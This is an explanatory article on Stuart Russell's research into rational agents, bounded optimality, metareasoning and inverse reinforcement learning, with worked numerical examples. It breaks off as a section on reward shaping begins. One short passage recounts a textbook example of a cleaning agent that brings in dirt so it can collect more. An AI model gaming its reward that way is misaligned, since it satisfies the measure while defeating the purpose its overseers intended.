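# Stuart Russell's early research on rational agents, bounded optimality and inverse reinforcement learning

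## The rational agent that Russell started from

Stuart Russell is a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author with Peter Norvig of the standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. He earned a physics degree at Oxford in 1982 and a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 1986, then joined the Berkeley faculty, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Stuart Russell*. He later became a prominent voice on the risks of advanced AI.

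Russell's early research, from the late 1980s to 2012, dealt largely with how a machine should act when it has too little time and memory to work out the best action, and how to infer an agent's goals from its behavior. Both problems grew out of the rational agent model, which Russell took from economics and decision theory. The model has a goal, a way of choosing actions and a machine that does the choosing. Over the years, Russell changed which of these he took as given and which he treated as the problem.

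### Agents, programs and machines

Until the mid-1980s, most research at the core of AI dealt with isolated reasoning tasks, for which people supplied the inputs and interpreted the outputs. *Computational Intelligence*, a survey by Jordan and Russell from the late 1990s, gives the example of early medical expert systems, some of which took a complete list of symptoms and returned the most likely diagnosis. A doctor also has to decide which tests to order, and it can be right to treat an unlikely but dangerous illness before a likely but harmless one. Reasoning matters here because it leads to action. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) applied the same idea to intelligence in general, defining it as "the ability to act successfully".

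An agent, on this view, is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. Each thing it perceives is called a percept. The agent function is the abstract mapping from all the agent's percepts so far to its next action. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, write it as *f*: *O*ᵗ → *A*, where *O*ᵗ is the set of possible percept histories up to time *t* and *A* is the set of actions. The agent program is the code that produces the behaviour, and the architecture is the machine that runs it.

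A pocket calculator shows the difference between an agent function and an agent program. In *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of their textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) treat the calculator's square-root key as a very simple agent whose percepts are keystrokes and whose action is to display a number. One could write out its agent function as an enormous table of numbers and their square roots. The program can be a few lines that start with a guess of 1 and improve it by Newton's method until its square is close enough to the number entered. For chess, the table would need about 35¹⁰⁰ entries (roughly 10¹⁵⁴), so nobody could write it down. The function still exists as a mathematical object, and a designer can ask which programs come close to it.

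The architecture matters because computing takes time. A machine can carry out only a limited number of instructions in one time step, and if the program has not reached a decision by the end of the step, the agent does nothing or repeats what it was doing. This behavior is also part of the agent function, so the same program may produce a different agent function on a slower machine, where actions come later or not at all.

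Russell and Norvig built their 1995 textbook around this picture. They wrote that "agent = architecture + program" and that the job of AI is to design the program. The publisher's description, InformIT's *Artificial Intelligence* (1995), presents the intelligent agent as the book's unifying theme, and the table of contents runs from search and logic through planning, probability and learning to language, vision and robotics. The textbook treats these subjects, which researchers had often pursued separately, as different ways of getting from percepts to actions.

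Russell and Norvig's running example is an automated taxi. A simple reflex program brakes when the brake lights of the car in front come on. A program with some memory can compare the last two camera frames, or keep track of a car that the mirror no longer shows. If the program also has a goal, such as the passenger's destination, it can choose which way to turn at a junction. If it also has a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is, it can trade speed against safety. By 1998, Jordan and Russell could write that modern AI textbooks agreed that the field is about designing intelligent agents.

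The standard of success comes from outside the agent. Russell and Norvig wanted an objective performance measure "imposed by some authority", because an agent asked to rate itself might be deluded. Russell and Subramanian also treated the utility function as external. It defines the designer's problem, and the agent's program need not represent it. In a textbook footnote, Russell and Norvig described how a measure can go wrong. A clever cleaning agent rewarded for the amount of dirt it collects may bring in a load of dirt each morning and clean it up. They advised measuring the cleanliness of the floor instead, which they admitted is harder than weighing dirt. Getting the measure right was the job of whoever set it, and the agent's task was to score well on it.

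### Expected utility

To say what a rational agent does when it cannot be sure of the result, Russell relied on expected utility: the average value of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A pair of gambles from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* makes the arithmetic easy. In one, a person has an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20. In the other the stakes are the same but the chance of losing is two in three. If each euro counts equally, the expected utilities are

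- ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5
- ⅔ × (−10) + ⅓ × 20 = 0

and the rational choice is the gamble with even odds.

One euro rarely matters exactly as much as another, and many outcomes have no price, so the formal theory starts from preferences instead of money. Russell and Subramanian trace this theory to the philosopher Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work on games. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, von Neumann and Morgenstern's argument needs three conditions. First, the person can compare any two gambles, and their preferences never run in a circle. Second, if one gamble is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Third, mixing the same gamble, in the same proportion, into two others does not reverse the preference between them.

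Anyone whose preferences meet these conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. The condition about mixtures suggests a way to find the utilities. If the best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst has a utility of 0, then an outcome that the person finds exactly as good as a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst has a utility of 0.7. The theorem applies to any preferences that meet the conditions, whether or not those preferences are wise or kind.

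Maximising expected utility does not require knowing the future. Russell and Norvig imagine a man who sees an old friend across the Champs-Élysées, finds no traffic nearby and starts to cross, but is crushed by a cargo door that falls from a passing airliner. Crossing was rational because, on the evidence he had, it would almost always have gone well. Crossing a busy road without looking would be irrational, even if the pedestrian's percepts contained no truck. Looking first is an available action that takes little effort, so a rational agent would do it.

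### Decisions in sequence

A gamble involves one choice and one outcome, but most agents face a series of choices, each of which changes what they can do next. This is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, a reward function that scores how good each state is, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the simplifying assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

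A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state. It is the agent function for an agent that can see the whole state and so does not need to remember its past percepts.

Suppose a taxi driver can take a €5 fare now or drive empty to the airport, which takes three time steps and offers an 80% chance of a €10 fare. Ignoring later fares, the airport trip brings in €8 on average, but the driver must multiply this by the discount factor three times because the money arrives three steps later. With a factor of 0.9, the trip is worth 8 × 0.9³, or about €5.83, so the driver should go. With a factor of 0.5, it is worth €1, so the driver should take the €5 fare. Changing the discount factor can therefore change the best policy even when the rewards stay the same. Discounting also keeps the total reward finite when there is no last step. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever,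 with a factor of 0.9, adds up to 10.

The value of a state under a policy is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from there on. If *R* is the reward function, γ the discount factor and π the policy, then

*V*(*s*) = *R*(*s*) + γ Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, π(*s*)) *V*(*s*′)

The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted average value of the states that may come next. An optimal policy gives every state the highest value it can have. Dynamic programming, a family of methods from operations research, finds such a policy by starting with rough values and repeatedly correcting them with a similar equation until they settle. Reinforcement learning looks for a good policy through experience, using signals of how well the agent is doing rather than examples of correct behaviour. In both cases, someone supplies the rewards and the method produces a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning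 instead infers the rewards from behaviour.

### Perfect rationality and the chess clock

Perfect rationality means always taking the action with the highest expected utility, regardless of the time needed to find it. In Russell and Subramanian's notation, *V*(*f*, *E*) is the utility of the history that agent function *f* produces in environment *E*. If the designer does not know which environment the agent will meet, *V* is the probability-weighted average over the possible environments. The perfectly rational agent has the function that maximizes *V* among all possible functions, whether or not a machine could implement it.

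Russell and Subramanian used chess to illustrate the problem. Their example is an ordinary personal computer that plays human grandmasters under tournament rules. The perfect agent function would win the most points on average against these opponents. A programmer can write code that searches every line of play to the end of the game and picks the best move against the best replies. Given long enough, the program will find that move, but it keeps searching even after the flag on the chess clock falls, which means a loss on time. The flag is a percept that the perfect agent function takes into account and this program ignores.

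A chess program that searches the whole game has calculative rationality, meaning that it eventually returns the action that would have been right when it began to think. Russell and Subramanian say such a program may take 10⁵⁰ times too long, a gap that no plausible improvement in hardware could close. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, often examined more than a billion positions before a move, according to Jordan and Russell, but it came nowhere near searching the whole game. Chess is also easier than most problems an agent faces, because the rules are known and the whole board is visible. Jordan and Russell granted that the worst case can be misleading, since an agent mostly meets typical problems and can learn from similar ones, but they still thought people are far from perfectly rational.

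AI researchers aimed at calculative rationality because John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, wanted to settle what a program could do in principle before asking what it could do in practice. Russell and Subramanian thought this order was probably right in the early days. Researchers then built programs that would be correct given unlimited time and looked for ways to speed them up. Russell and Subramanian suspected that such designs are a poor starting point for finding the program that does best in the time available, but admitted they had not proved it. Another approach was to allow only problems that a machine can solve exactly and quickly. That works for some database systems, but Jordan and Russell did not see how it would lead to general intelligence.

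Russell had already raised the issue in *Do the Right Thing* (1991), written with Eric Wefald. According to Furcy's (1999) summary of the first chapter, Russell and Wefald objected that logicians and decision theorists judged only the action that the reasoning produced, when they should have judged the deliberation and the action together.

### Simon, Good and the cost of thinking

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, had been making a related complaint since the 1950s. People and firms lack the information and computing power that perfect rationality assumes. Simon proposed that they satisfice, meaning that they set an aspiration level, look through the options and take one that reaches it. For example, a driver looking for a parking space may take one that is near enough without checking every street.

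It is hard to decide where to set the aspiration level. A driver who insists on a space by the door may circle for an hour, while one who accepts any space may have to walk a mile. Finding the best threshold means weighing the chance of a better space against the time spent looking, which is the kind of calculation the driver hoped to avoid. Tash (1994), in *Formal Rationality and Limited Agents*, made the general point that choosing the thresholds is itself a decision problem, and not obviously a simpler one. Russell and Subramanian added that researchers could calculate the best aspiration level for certain problems, but left the rest of the agent's design fixed. Simon was mainly trying to explain how people cope, and satisficing may well describe that. Russell needed a standard for building machines, and did not want to copy human habits that might be accidents of evolution.

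The mathematician I. J. Good came closer to what Russell wanted. In 1971 Good distinguished ordinary "type I" rationality from "type II", which he defined as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". The statistician Leonard Savage had described a case that calls for type II rationality, in which someone has to bet on a remote digit of π. Under the ordinary theory, the bettor should compute the digit, because its value follows logically from what the bettor already knows. A type II agent would guess if the computation cost more than the prize.

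Good applied the idea to chess. A type II agent would examine whichever positions lead it to the best move it can find within the time limit for each move. But somebody, or some part of the program, has to choose those positions, and choosing them well can take more computation than the search itself. Good's own procedure for choosing them was simple and nearly practical, but Russell and Subramanian pointed out that it was far from optimal. They could see no way to justify it for a single decision, since a better sequence of computations always existed. A rule that takes so little computation makes sense only as part of a program that will face many decisions. Russell and Subramanian allowed that Good and Simon may have had whole designs in mind, but Good and Simon had both written about finding the right deliberation for each decision. Russell and Subramanian chose to optimise the program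 instead, which is the idea behind bounded optimality.

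## Limited time to think: metareasoning and bounded optimality, 1989 to 1997

Before Russell turned to whole programs, he worked with Eric Wefald on the narrower question of which computation an agent should do next. Their papers from the late 1980s led to *Do the Right Thing* (1991). Russell and Wefald treated a computation as a kind of action that takes time and is worth doing only if it leads to a better choice in the world. Metareasoning is reasoning about which computations to perform and when to stop and act. In 2017, Russell said that metareasoning and bounded optimality were the work from that period he was proudest of.

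### The value of a computation

An agent that has been thinking for a while has a current best action, which it would take if it had to stop now. Further thinking improves the outcome only if it changes that choice. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, a summary of part of the book, gives the value of a computation *S* as

*V*(*S*) = Δ(*S*) − *TC*(|*S*|)

Here Δ(*S*) is the improvement in the utility of the chosen action, |*S*| is the time the computation takes, and *TC* is the cost of that time. The ideal agent keeps doing the computation with the highest value until none has a positive value, and then acts.

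The agent cannot know what a computation will find before doing it, so it has to use the expected improvement. Suppose the best action is worth 10 by current estimates and a rival is worth 8. A computation will revise the rival's value to 14 with a probability of 0.25, or to 6 with a probability of 0.75. If the answer is 6, the agent keeps its first choice and gains nothing. If the answer is 14, the agent switches and gains 4. The expected gain is

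0.25 × (14 − 10) + 0.75 × 0 = 1.0

The computation is worthwhile only if the time it takes reduces utility by less than 1.0. A computation that could never raise the rival's estimated value above 10 would be worthless, even if it made the estimate much more accurate.

In the formula, the cost of time depends only on how long the computation takes, not on which action follows. This assumption suits a passenger who keeps a taxi waiting with the meter running. It suits a driver approaching a junction less well, because a delay may rule out turning left but not going straight on.

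The agent also needs probabilities for the possible results of the computation. Russell and Wefald's game-playing program took them from statistics on how looking further ahead had changed its estimates in the past.

Eric Horvitz, then at Stanford, was working on the same problem. Horvitz and colleagues (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, also defined an expected value of computation. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, pointed out that metareasoning takes time away from solving the problem itself. A further level of reasoning could decide how much metareasoning to do, but that would take time too, and so on without end. Russell and Wefald avoided this regress by using approximations quick enough to compute at every step.

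### Othello and the 15-puzzle

Most game programs of the time used alpha-beta search, which looks a fixed number of moves ahead and skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) introduced the program MGSS\*, which first expands the positions where it estimates that further computation is most valuable. It soundly beat alpha-beta at the board game Othello while expanding significantly fewer positions, with both programs using the same function to score positions.

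MGSS\* generated every reply to a position at once. That can be wasteful, since a single strong reply by the opponent may be enough to show that a move is bad. Russell (1990), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, extended the method to examine one reply at a time. He played the new version, MGSS2, against alpha-beta at two search depths:

| Alpha-beta's search depth | Wins for MGSS2 | Wins for alpha-beta | Nodes for MGSS2 | Nodes for alpha-beta |
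|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

At depth 6, alpha-beta searched about 60 times as many nodes, or positions, as MGSS2 and still lost more games than it won. But there were only eight games, and Russell called the results preliminary. He also reported no running times. MGSS2 has to do a fairly complicated calculation to choose each node, so the saving in time was probably smaller than the saving in nodes.

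Russell and Wefald also applied the method to problems without an opponent. Prasangsit's (1999) summary of *Do the Right Thing* describes experiments on robot path planning and on the 15-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. The agent looks for the move with the lowest estimated cost, and a move's estimate is the lowest among the positions at the edge of the search beyond it. To replace the current best move, the search has to raise every low estimate beyond that move. If one stays low, the move remains the best and the work on the others is wasted, so the program starts with the position whose estimate is least likely to rise far enough.

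### Why looking one step ahead is not enough

To keep the calculation manageable, Russell and Wefald valued each computation as if it were the last one before acting. This one-step assumption can make an agent stop too soon. Suppose again that the best action is worth 10 and its rival 8, and that each of two computations will move the rival up or down by 1.5 with equal probability. After one computation the rival is worth 9.5 or 6.5, so the choice stays the same. A one-step agent therefore gives that computation no value and acts at once. After two computations, there is a one-in-four chance that the rival is worth 11, so doing both improves the chosen action's value by 0.25 × (11 − 10) = 0.25 on average.

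The agent can do better by waiting for the first computation's result before deciding whether to run the second. If the first lowers the rival to 6.5, the second can only bring it back to 8, so the agent should stop. This policy takes 1.5 computations on average for the same expected gain as committing to both in advance, and starting is worthwhile as long as the time each computation takes is worth less than about 0.17.

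Russell and Wefald recognized in their 1989 paper that the assumption does not hold in general. *Learning to select computations* (2017) avoids it by using a definition that values a computation as if the agent will compute optimally afterwards. That is the right quantity, but calculating it requires planning a whole sequence of computations.

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, treated this planning problem as a Markov decision process. The state is the set of results so far. Each computation incurs a penalty *c*, and stopping earns a reward equal to the estimated value of the best action. They proved that the optimal policy continues whenever the one-step rule does, so the one-step rule can stop too early but never too late.

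They also showed that the optimal policy's average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by *c*. If knowing everything in advance would be worth 2 and *c* is 0.1, the average cannot exceed 20. The agent will almost certainly stop eventually, but there may be no limit on the number of computations in a particular case. Suppose one action succeeds half the time and another succeeds either one-third or two-thirds of the time. The agent can simulate the second action to learn which. Successes and failures may keep cancelling out, leaving the agent as unsure as when it began, and if *c* is small enough it should continue.

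The value of investigating an action also depends on the other actions available. In another of Hay and colleagues' examples, one action is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and a second is worth 0.25 or 1.75, with both values equally likely in each case. Learning the value of either action subtracts 0.2 from the agent's payoff. If there is no other good option, the agent should investigate the first, because learning the value of the second alone would not change its choice. If there is also a safe option worth 1, investigating the second is better, because the agent can take the safe option if the second turns out to be worth 0.25.

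Hay and colleagues tested these ideas on Go, where programs judged moves by simulating many games from them. The usual method for choosing which move to simulate, called UCT, came from the mathematics of slot machines. A gambler loses money on each pull of a bad machine, but simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one. UCT therefore simulates moves that look poor too rarely, and it has no built-in rule for when to stop. Hay and colleagues modified a Go program to choose the first move of each simulation by the value of information, and to save simulations for later turns when more would be of little use on the current one. On a 9 × 9 board, the modified program won up to 64% of games against the same program using UCT throughout.

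### From actions to programs

Bounded optimality instead deals with the regress by having the designer compare whole programs by how well they do, so any time a program spends on metareasoning counts against it. Russell later explained the change by asking what an agent should do if it cannot calculate what it should do, a question he thought had no answer. For a machine with limited speed and memory, one can only ask which program would do best on average across the decisions it will face.

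Russell and Subramanian define the bounded-optimal program as

*l*ₒₚₜ = argmax *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**), over the programs *l* that machine *M* can run

*V* is the expected utility of running program *l* on machine *M* across the possible environments **E**, and "argmax" means the program with the highest *V*. Unlike perfect rationality, bounded optimality is limited to agent functions that the machine can carry out in time.

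Such a program always exists because a finite machine can hold only finitely many programs. A chess computer with eight megabytes of memory has room for 2 to the power of 2²⁶ different programs. Only a small share of them play legal chess, but at least one must have the best expected results under tournament rules, though Russell and Subramanian did not identify which.

They credited Horvitz with using the term "bounded optimality" in 1987 to mean making the best use of computation given the expected problems and the limits on resources. *Do the Right Thing* already applied the term to an agent's program. The 1995 paper added a formal definition and proofs that particular programs met it.

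### Rules, deadlines and the mail

The proofs deal with a simple machine that runs a fixed sequence of decision rules. Each rule has a run time and a quality, which is the expected reward of the action it recommends. When time runs out, the machine takes the action recommended by the best rule it has finished. If the deadline is known, the best program runs the single highest-quality rule that will finish in time. If each unit of delay reduces the reward by a fixed amount, it runs the rule whose quality is highest after that reduction. If the deadline is unknown, it can help to run a quick rule first, so that the machine has an answer to fall back on while a slower rule runs.

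Take three rules with qualities and run times in seconds of (0.2, 2), (0.5, 5) and (0.7, 7), and a deadline that is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. Run in order, the rules finish after 2, 7 and 14 seconds. There is a 50% chance that the deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds, when the first rule's answer is the best available, and a 30% chance that it falls between 7 and 10 seconds, when the second rule's answer is ready. The third rule never finishes in time. The value of the sequence is

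0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25

Running the second rule alone also gives 0.25. Running the quick rule first helps if the deadline falls between 2 and 5 seconds, but it delays the second rule's answer by 2 seconds, and here the two effects cancel out. The third rule alone gives only 0.21, despite having the highest quality.

Russell and Subramanian then simulated a mail sorter, which reads the postal code on each letter and must send it to a bin before the next one arrives. The machine could choose from 40 neural networks, of which the slower ones were more accurate, or reject a letter at once. At six letters a minute, the arrival rate at which both did best, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network, with no extra computing power. Its advantage grew when arrival times became less regular, because it usually had some answer ready. The simulation assumed a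 curve for the networks' accuracy, so the 7% figure does not show how much a working post office would gain.

The designer decided how much each result was worth. A correctly sorted letter scored 1, a missorted one 0 and a rejected one something in between. The optimal sequence leaves out any network whose accuracy is below the score for rejecting a letter. If the designer set that score at 0.95, the sorter would reject letters rather than use a network that was right 90% of the time, and by definition it would still be bounded-optimal. Metareasoning also depends on the designer's scores, because the value of a computation is how much it improves the score. In all this work, Russell studied how the machine should compute and took the objective as given.

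### Are the best programs too hard to find?

The definition guarantees that a best program exists but gives no method for finding it. The 1995 proofs cover fixed sequences of rules, which are far simpler than a program for chess or driving. Russell and Subramanian accepted that strict bounded optimality would probably be hard to achieve for more complex programs. Strict bounded optimality also depends on the exact machine, so a slightly faster or slower machine could have a different best program.

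Their reply was to relax the standard. Computer scientists who compare sorting algorithms usually ignore constant factors, because a method that scales well matters more than one that saves a single instruction. Asymptotic bounded optimality allows a similar margin. A program *l* meets this standard if there is some constant *k* such that, in all sufficiently complex environments,

*V*\*(*l*, *kM*, *n*, **E**) ≥ *V*\*(*l*′, *M*, *n*, **E**) for every other program *l*′

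*V*\* is the worst result across environments of complexity *n*, and *kM* is the machine *M* made *k* times faster. The program can match the best program if it runs on a faster machine.

Russell and Subramanian used this standard to build a "universal" program that does not need to know the deadline in advance. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then those for 2, 4, 8 and so on. A machine four times faster is enough for it to match the best program for the actual deadline. One factor of two makes up for the time spent on the earlier, shorter runs, and the other for a deadline that falls just before the next doubling.

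With the three rules above, the universal program does nothing for the 1-second deadline, runs the first rule for the 2-second and 4-second deadlines, and runs the third for the 8-second deadline. These runs would take 2 + 2 + 7 = 11 seconds on the original machine, but the faster one finishes them in 2.75 seconds with an answer of quality 0.7. The best sequence on the original machine takes 7 seconds to reach a quality of only 0.5.

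If no signal marks the deadline, the universal program also needs a rule for when to stop. When the penalty for delay follows a known pattern, Russell and Subramanian gave the program an aspiration level, the quality that the best program for that pattern would reach. Simon had also used aspiration levels, but setting this one requires someone to have already analysed the optimal program.

The reply therefore solves the problem of timing better than that of finding good programs. A designer who has a good program for each fixed deadline can combine them with a known increase in computing power, but somebody still has to find those programs. The definition also sets no limit on *k*, though Russell and Subramanian said they would be happy with the result unless *k* was enormous.

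They expected to use learning for much of the search for a good program. For their simple machine, they proved that if learning produces rules within ε of the best available and estimates their quality to within δ, the resulting program is very likely to be within ε + 2δ of the optimum. This learning happens before the agent starts work. An agent that learns as it works may not have enough memory for a single program that suits every situation, and may have to keep rewriting itself as its circumstances change.

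Russell argued more broadly for bounded optimality in *Rationality and Intelligence* (1997), which compared it with perfect rationality, calculative rationality and metalevel rationality as definitions of intelligence. Metalevel rationality is his name for Good's proposal that an agent choose the best computations for each decision. Russell considered asymptotic bounded optimality the more practical goal, and he still preferred bounded optimality in an update published in 2016.

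### People and language models

Psychologists used bounded optimality to explain human thinking. Lieder's *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality*, a summary of a 2018 Berkeley dissertation, draws on Russell and Subramanian to define "resource rationality". A resource-rational person uses the mental strategy that gives the best expected result after deducting for time and effort, choosing only from strategies the brain can carry out.

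Lieder applied this to anchoring, the tendency for a person's estimate to stay close to a number they have just thought about. In Lieder's model, people start from that number and adjust it step by step. Each adjustment takes time, so it can be rational to stop while the estimate is still biased. The model predicts more anchoring when the penalty for taking time is higher and less when the penalty for errors is higher, and two experiments confirmed both predictions. In a study of choices between gambles, however, people's decisions were on average at most 88% as resource-rational as they could have been.

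These explanations depend on what the researcher assumes about the brain's limits. Lieder's method lets researchers revise those assumptions when the predictions fail, so a good fit is weaker evidence for the model unless the revised version also predicts something new. Russell remarked that, with enough assumptions, one can present people's mistakes as the result of a well-designed program running on limited hardware.

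In 2025 and 2026, researchers applied similar reasoning about the value of further computation to language models, which can write out many intermediate steps before they answer. More steps can help with a hard proof, but they waste time and computing power on a sum the model has already got right. As with Russell and Wefald's Othello program, the difficulty is to predict whether another step will improve the result, using less computation than the step itself would take.

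## Inferring goals from behaviour: inverse reinforcement learning, 1998 to 2012

In 1998 Russell turned to the agent's objective, which he had so far taken as given. He described the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which an observer watches an agent that already acts well and tries to work out the reward function it is optimising. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Adams, Cody and Beling, 2022) lists what Russell assumed the observer has: the agent's behaviour over time and in varied circumstances, measurements of the information that reaches the agent, and a model of its environment. Russell outlined several directions for research but proposed no method for finding the reward function.

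Russell's motive was partly scientific. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018), he saw a use for IRL in modelling human and animal behaviour, because such models are hard to write by hand. For instance, an animal looking for food may weigh calories against distance and danger, but researchers cannot ask it how much each one matters.

There was also a practical motive, since a skilled driver can demonstrate good driving more easily than say exactly how much speed is worth a given loss of safety. Even fitting a peg into a hole using camera images takes a non-trivial reward function, according to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). A machine that has inferred what a driver values can also plan a new route when a bridge closes, whereas a copied route becomes useless. A later paper by Russell and Andrew Ng, quoted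 in The Gradient's introduction *Learning from humans* (2018), calls the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Experiments by Piot and colleagues in 2013, summarised by Adams and colleagues, partly support this claim. Inferring the reward worked better than copying when the environment's transition probabilities changed, but worse when they stayed the same and the rewards were complicated.

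Control engineers and economists had worked on similar problems earlier. Adams and colleagues trace inverse optimal control to Rudolf Kalman's work on "inverse optimality" in 1964. Early methods did not use expert demonstrations, but by the 2010s the field had more or less merged with IRL. Economists did use records of behaviour. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, describes methods that Rust published in 1987 and Hotz and Miller in 1993 for inferring preferences from a series of choices, such as workers' choices between job offers.

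### Which rewards fit the behaviour?

The first algorithms came two years after Russell's proposal. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) begins with the easiest case, a Markov decision process with finitely many states. The observer knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the action the agent takes in every state, but not the rewards.

To test a candidate reward function, the observer first works out what the agent's policy would be worth under it. Number the actions so that the agent's choice in each state is *a*₁. Let *R* be the list of rewards, one for each state, and *P*ₐ₁ the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under *a*₁. In this notation, the equation for the value of a policy becomes

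*V* = *R* + γ*P*ₐ₁*V*, which gives *V* = (*I* − γ*P*ₐ₁)⁻¹*R*

where *I* is the identity matrix. Multiplying by the inverse adds up all the discounted rewards to come.

The observer then compares actions. Because the reward depends only on the state, the agent collects the same reward now whatever it does, and one action is better than another only if it leads to better states. The policy is optimal if *P*ₐ₁*V* ≥ *P*ₐ*V* in every state, for every other action *a*. Substituting for *V* gives Ng and Russell's condition:

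(*P*ₐ₁ − *P*ₐ)(*I* − γ*P*ₐ₁)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0

A reward function makes the observed policy optimal exactly when it meets this condition.

For example, a taxi driver has two places to wait, state 1 and state 2, can move to either at each step, and always chooses state 2. Starting in state 2 instead of state 1 changes only the first reward, since the driver will be in state 2 from then on. The difference in value is therefore *R*₂ − *R*₁, and the condition reduces to *R*₂ ≥ *R*₁. The rewards (0, 1), (−3, 100) and (0, 0) all satisfy it.

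A reward function that gives every state the same reward, such as zero, fits any behaviour, because every policy then has the same value and none beats the observed one. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. It raises the question of identifiability, which is whether the observed behaviour is enough to single out one reward function.

The condition also requires the observed agent to be perfectly rational, at least within the model, a standard that Russell had spent a decade criticising. Ng and Russell identified suboptimal agents as an important problem for later work.

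### Picking one answer

Ng and Russell dealt with degeneracy by adding preferences about what a sensible reward function looks like. They preferred rewards under which the agent's action beats the next-best action by a wide margin, and rewards that are zero in most states. In each state *s*, the margin is the smallest value of (*P*ₐ₁(*s*) − *P*ₐ(*s*))*V* over the other actions *a*, where *P*(*s*) is the row of the table for that state. The observer looks for the *R* that maximises

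Σ margin(*s*) − λ Σ |*R*(*s*)|

while meeting the condition above and keeping every reward between −*R*ₘₐₓ and *R*ₘₐₓ. Without this cap, the observer could double all the rewards and so double the margins, without end. The number λ sets the penalty on rewards, and raising it pushes more of them to zero. This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently.

In the taxi example, the margin is *R*₂ − *R*₁ in both states, so with a cap of 1 the program maximises

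2(*R*₂ − *R*₁) − λ(|*R*₁| + |*R*₂|)

Raising *R*₂ from 0 to 1 adds 2 to the margins and λ to the penalty. Lowering *R*₁ from 0 to −1 does the same. If λ is below 2, both changes improve the objective and the program returns (−1, 1). If λ is above 2, it returns (0, 0). The driver's behaviour is the same in both cases, so whether the driver appears to care about anything depends only on the choice of λ.

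Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, derived a general formula for the value of λ above which all the inferred rewards are zero. They suggested searching for a value just below it to get the simplest answer that is not all zeros. They also allowed the observer to rule out negative rewards in advance. In the taxi example, this changes the answer from (−1, 1) to (0, 1), so the observer infers that the driver is indifferent to state 1 instead of disliking it.

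### Large state spaces and sampled behaviour

An observer cannot list a separate reward for every state when there are infinitely many. Ng and Russell's second algorithm instead builds the reward from known features of the state,

*R*(*s*) = α₁φ₁(*s*) + α₂φ₂(*s*) + … + α*d*φ*d*(*s*)

where each φ is a feature, such as a car's speed, and each α is a weight between −1 and 1 that the algorithm has to find. The value of a policy is then the same weighted sum of its values for the separate features, so the problem remains a linear program. The program checks the condition only at a sample of states. It may also turn out that no useful combination of the features makes the observed policy optimal everywhere, so the algorithm tolerates failures but counts them double. A margin of 3 in one state and −1 in another scores 3 − 2 = 1.

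The third algorithm does without the full policy and uses recorded runs of behaviour, along with a simulator of the environment. It estimates the agent's total for each feature from the runs and starts with a random policy for comparison. It then

1. finds the weights that make the agent's behaviour look best against all the comparison policies so far;
2. finds the optimal policy for the reward function with those weights;
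3. adds that policy to the comparison set and repeats.

In each round, the program looks for a reward function that explains why the agent did not behave like the latest rival policy. Each round also requires solving an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. In the Brown University lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior*, Parr (2024) judged the algorithm not very practical but an important first step.

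Ng and Russell tried all three algorithms on small problems, which the programmer Shaz-5 describes and reimplements in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*. The first was a 5 × 5 grid. The agent started in the lower-left corner and headed for the upper-right one, but 30% of its moves went in a random direction. The reimplementation recovered a reward function close to the true one from the agent's policy. The second was the "mountain car", which has to reach the top of a hill and loses 1 point for every step. The state is the car's position and velocity. The algorithm built the reward from 26 bell-shaped functions of position and recovered the structure of the true reward. For the sampled version, the grid became a continuous square with a reward in one corner. Each move covered 0.2 of the side, plus some noise, and the solutions were reasonable.

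These tests suited the method because the true reward in the grids sat in one small area, and the penalty λ favours solutions of that kind. An agent with many mild likes and dislikes would have been a harder test.

Zhu and colleagues ran the first algorithm on a 16 × 16 grid. The recovered rewards had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the true ones, where random rewards would score around 0, and the resulting policy matched the original in 94% of states. Since the program allows only rewards that make the original policy optimal, the other 6% were presumably ties between equally good actions. They also pointed out that the behaviour of an agent pursuing one goal after another may fit no single reward function except zero. They proposed splitting the record wherever the goal changed and inferring a reward for each part, which requires knowing where the changes were.

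### What reward shaping implies

Russell had already helped to prove a result that explains much of this ambiguity. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell studied reward shaping, in which a designer adds bonuses to help a machine learn faster. A badly chosen bonus can change what the machine learns to do, so they asked which bonuses never change the optimal policy.

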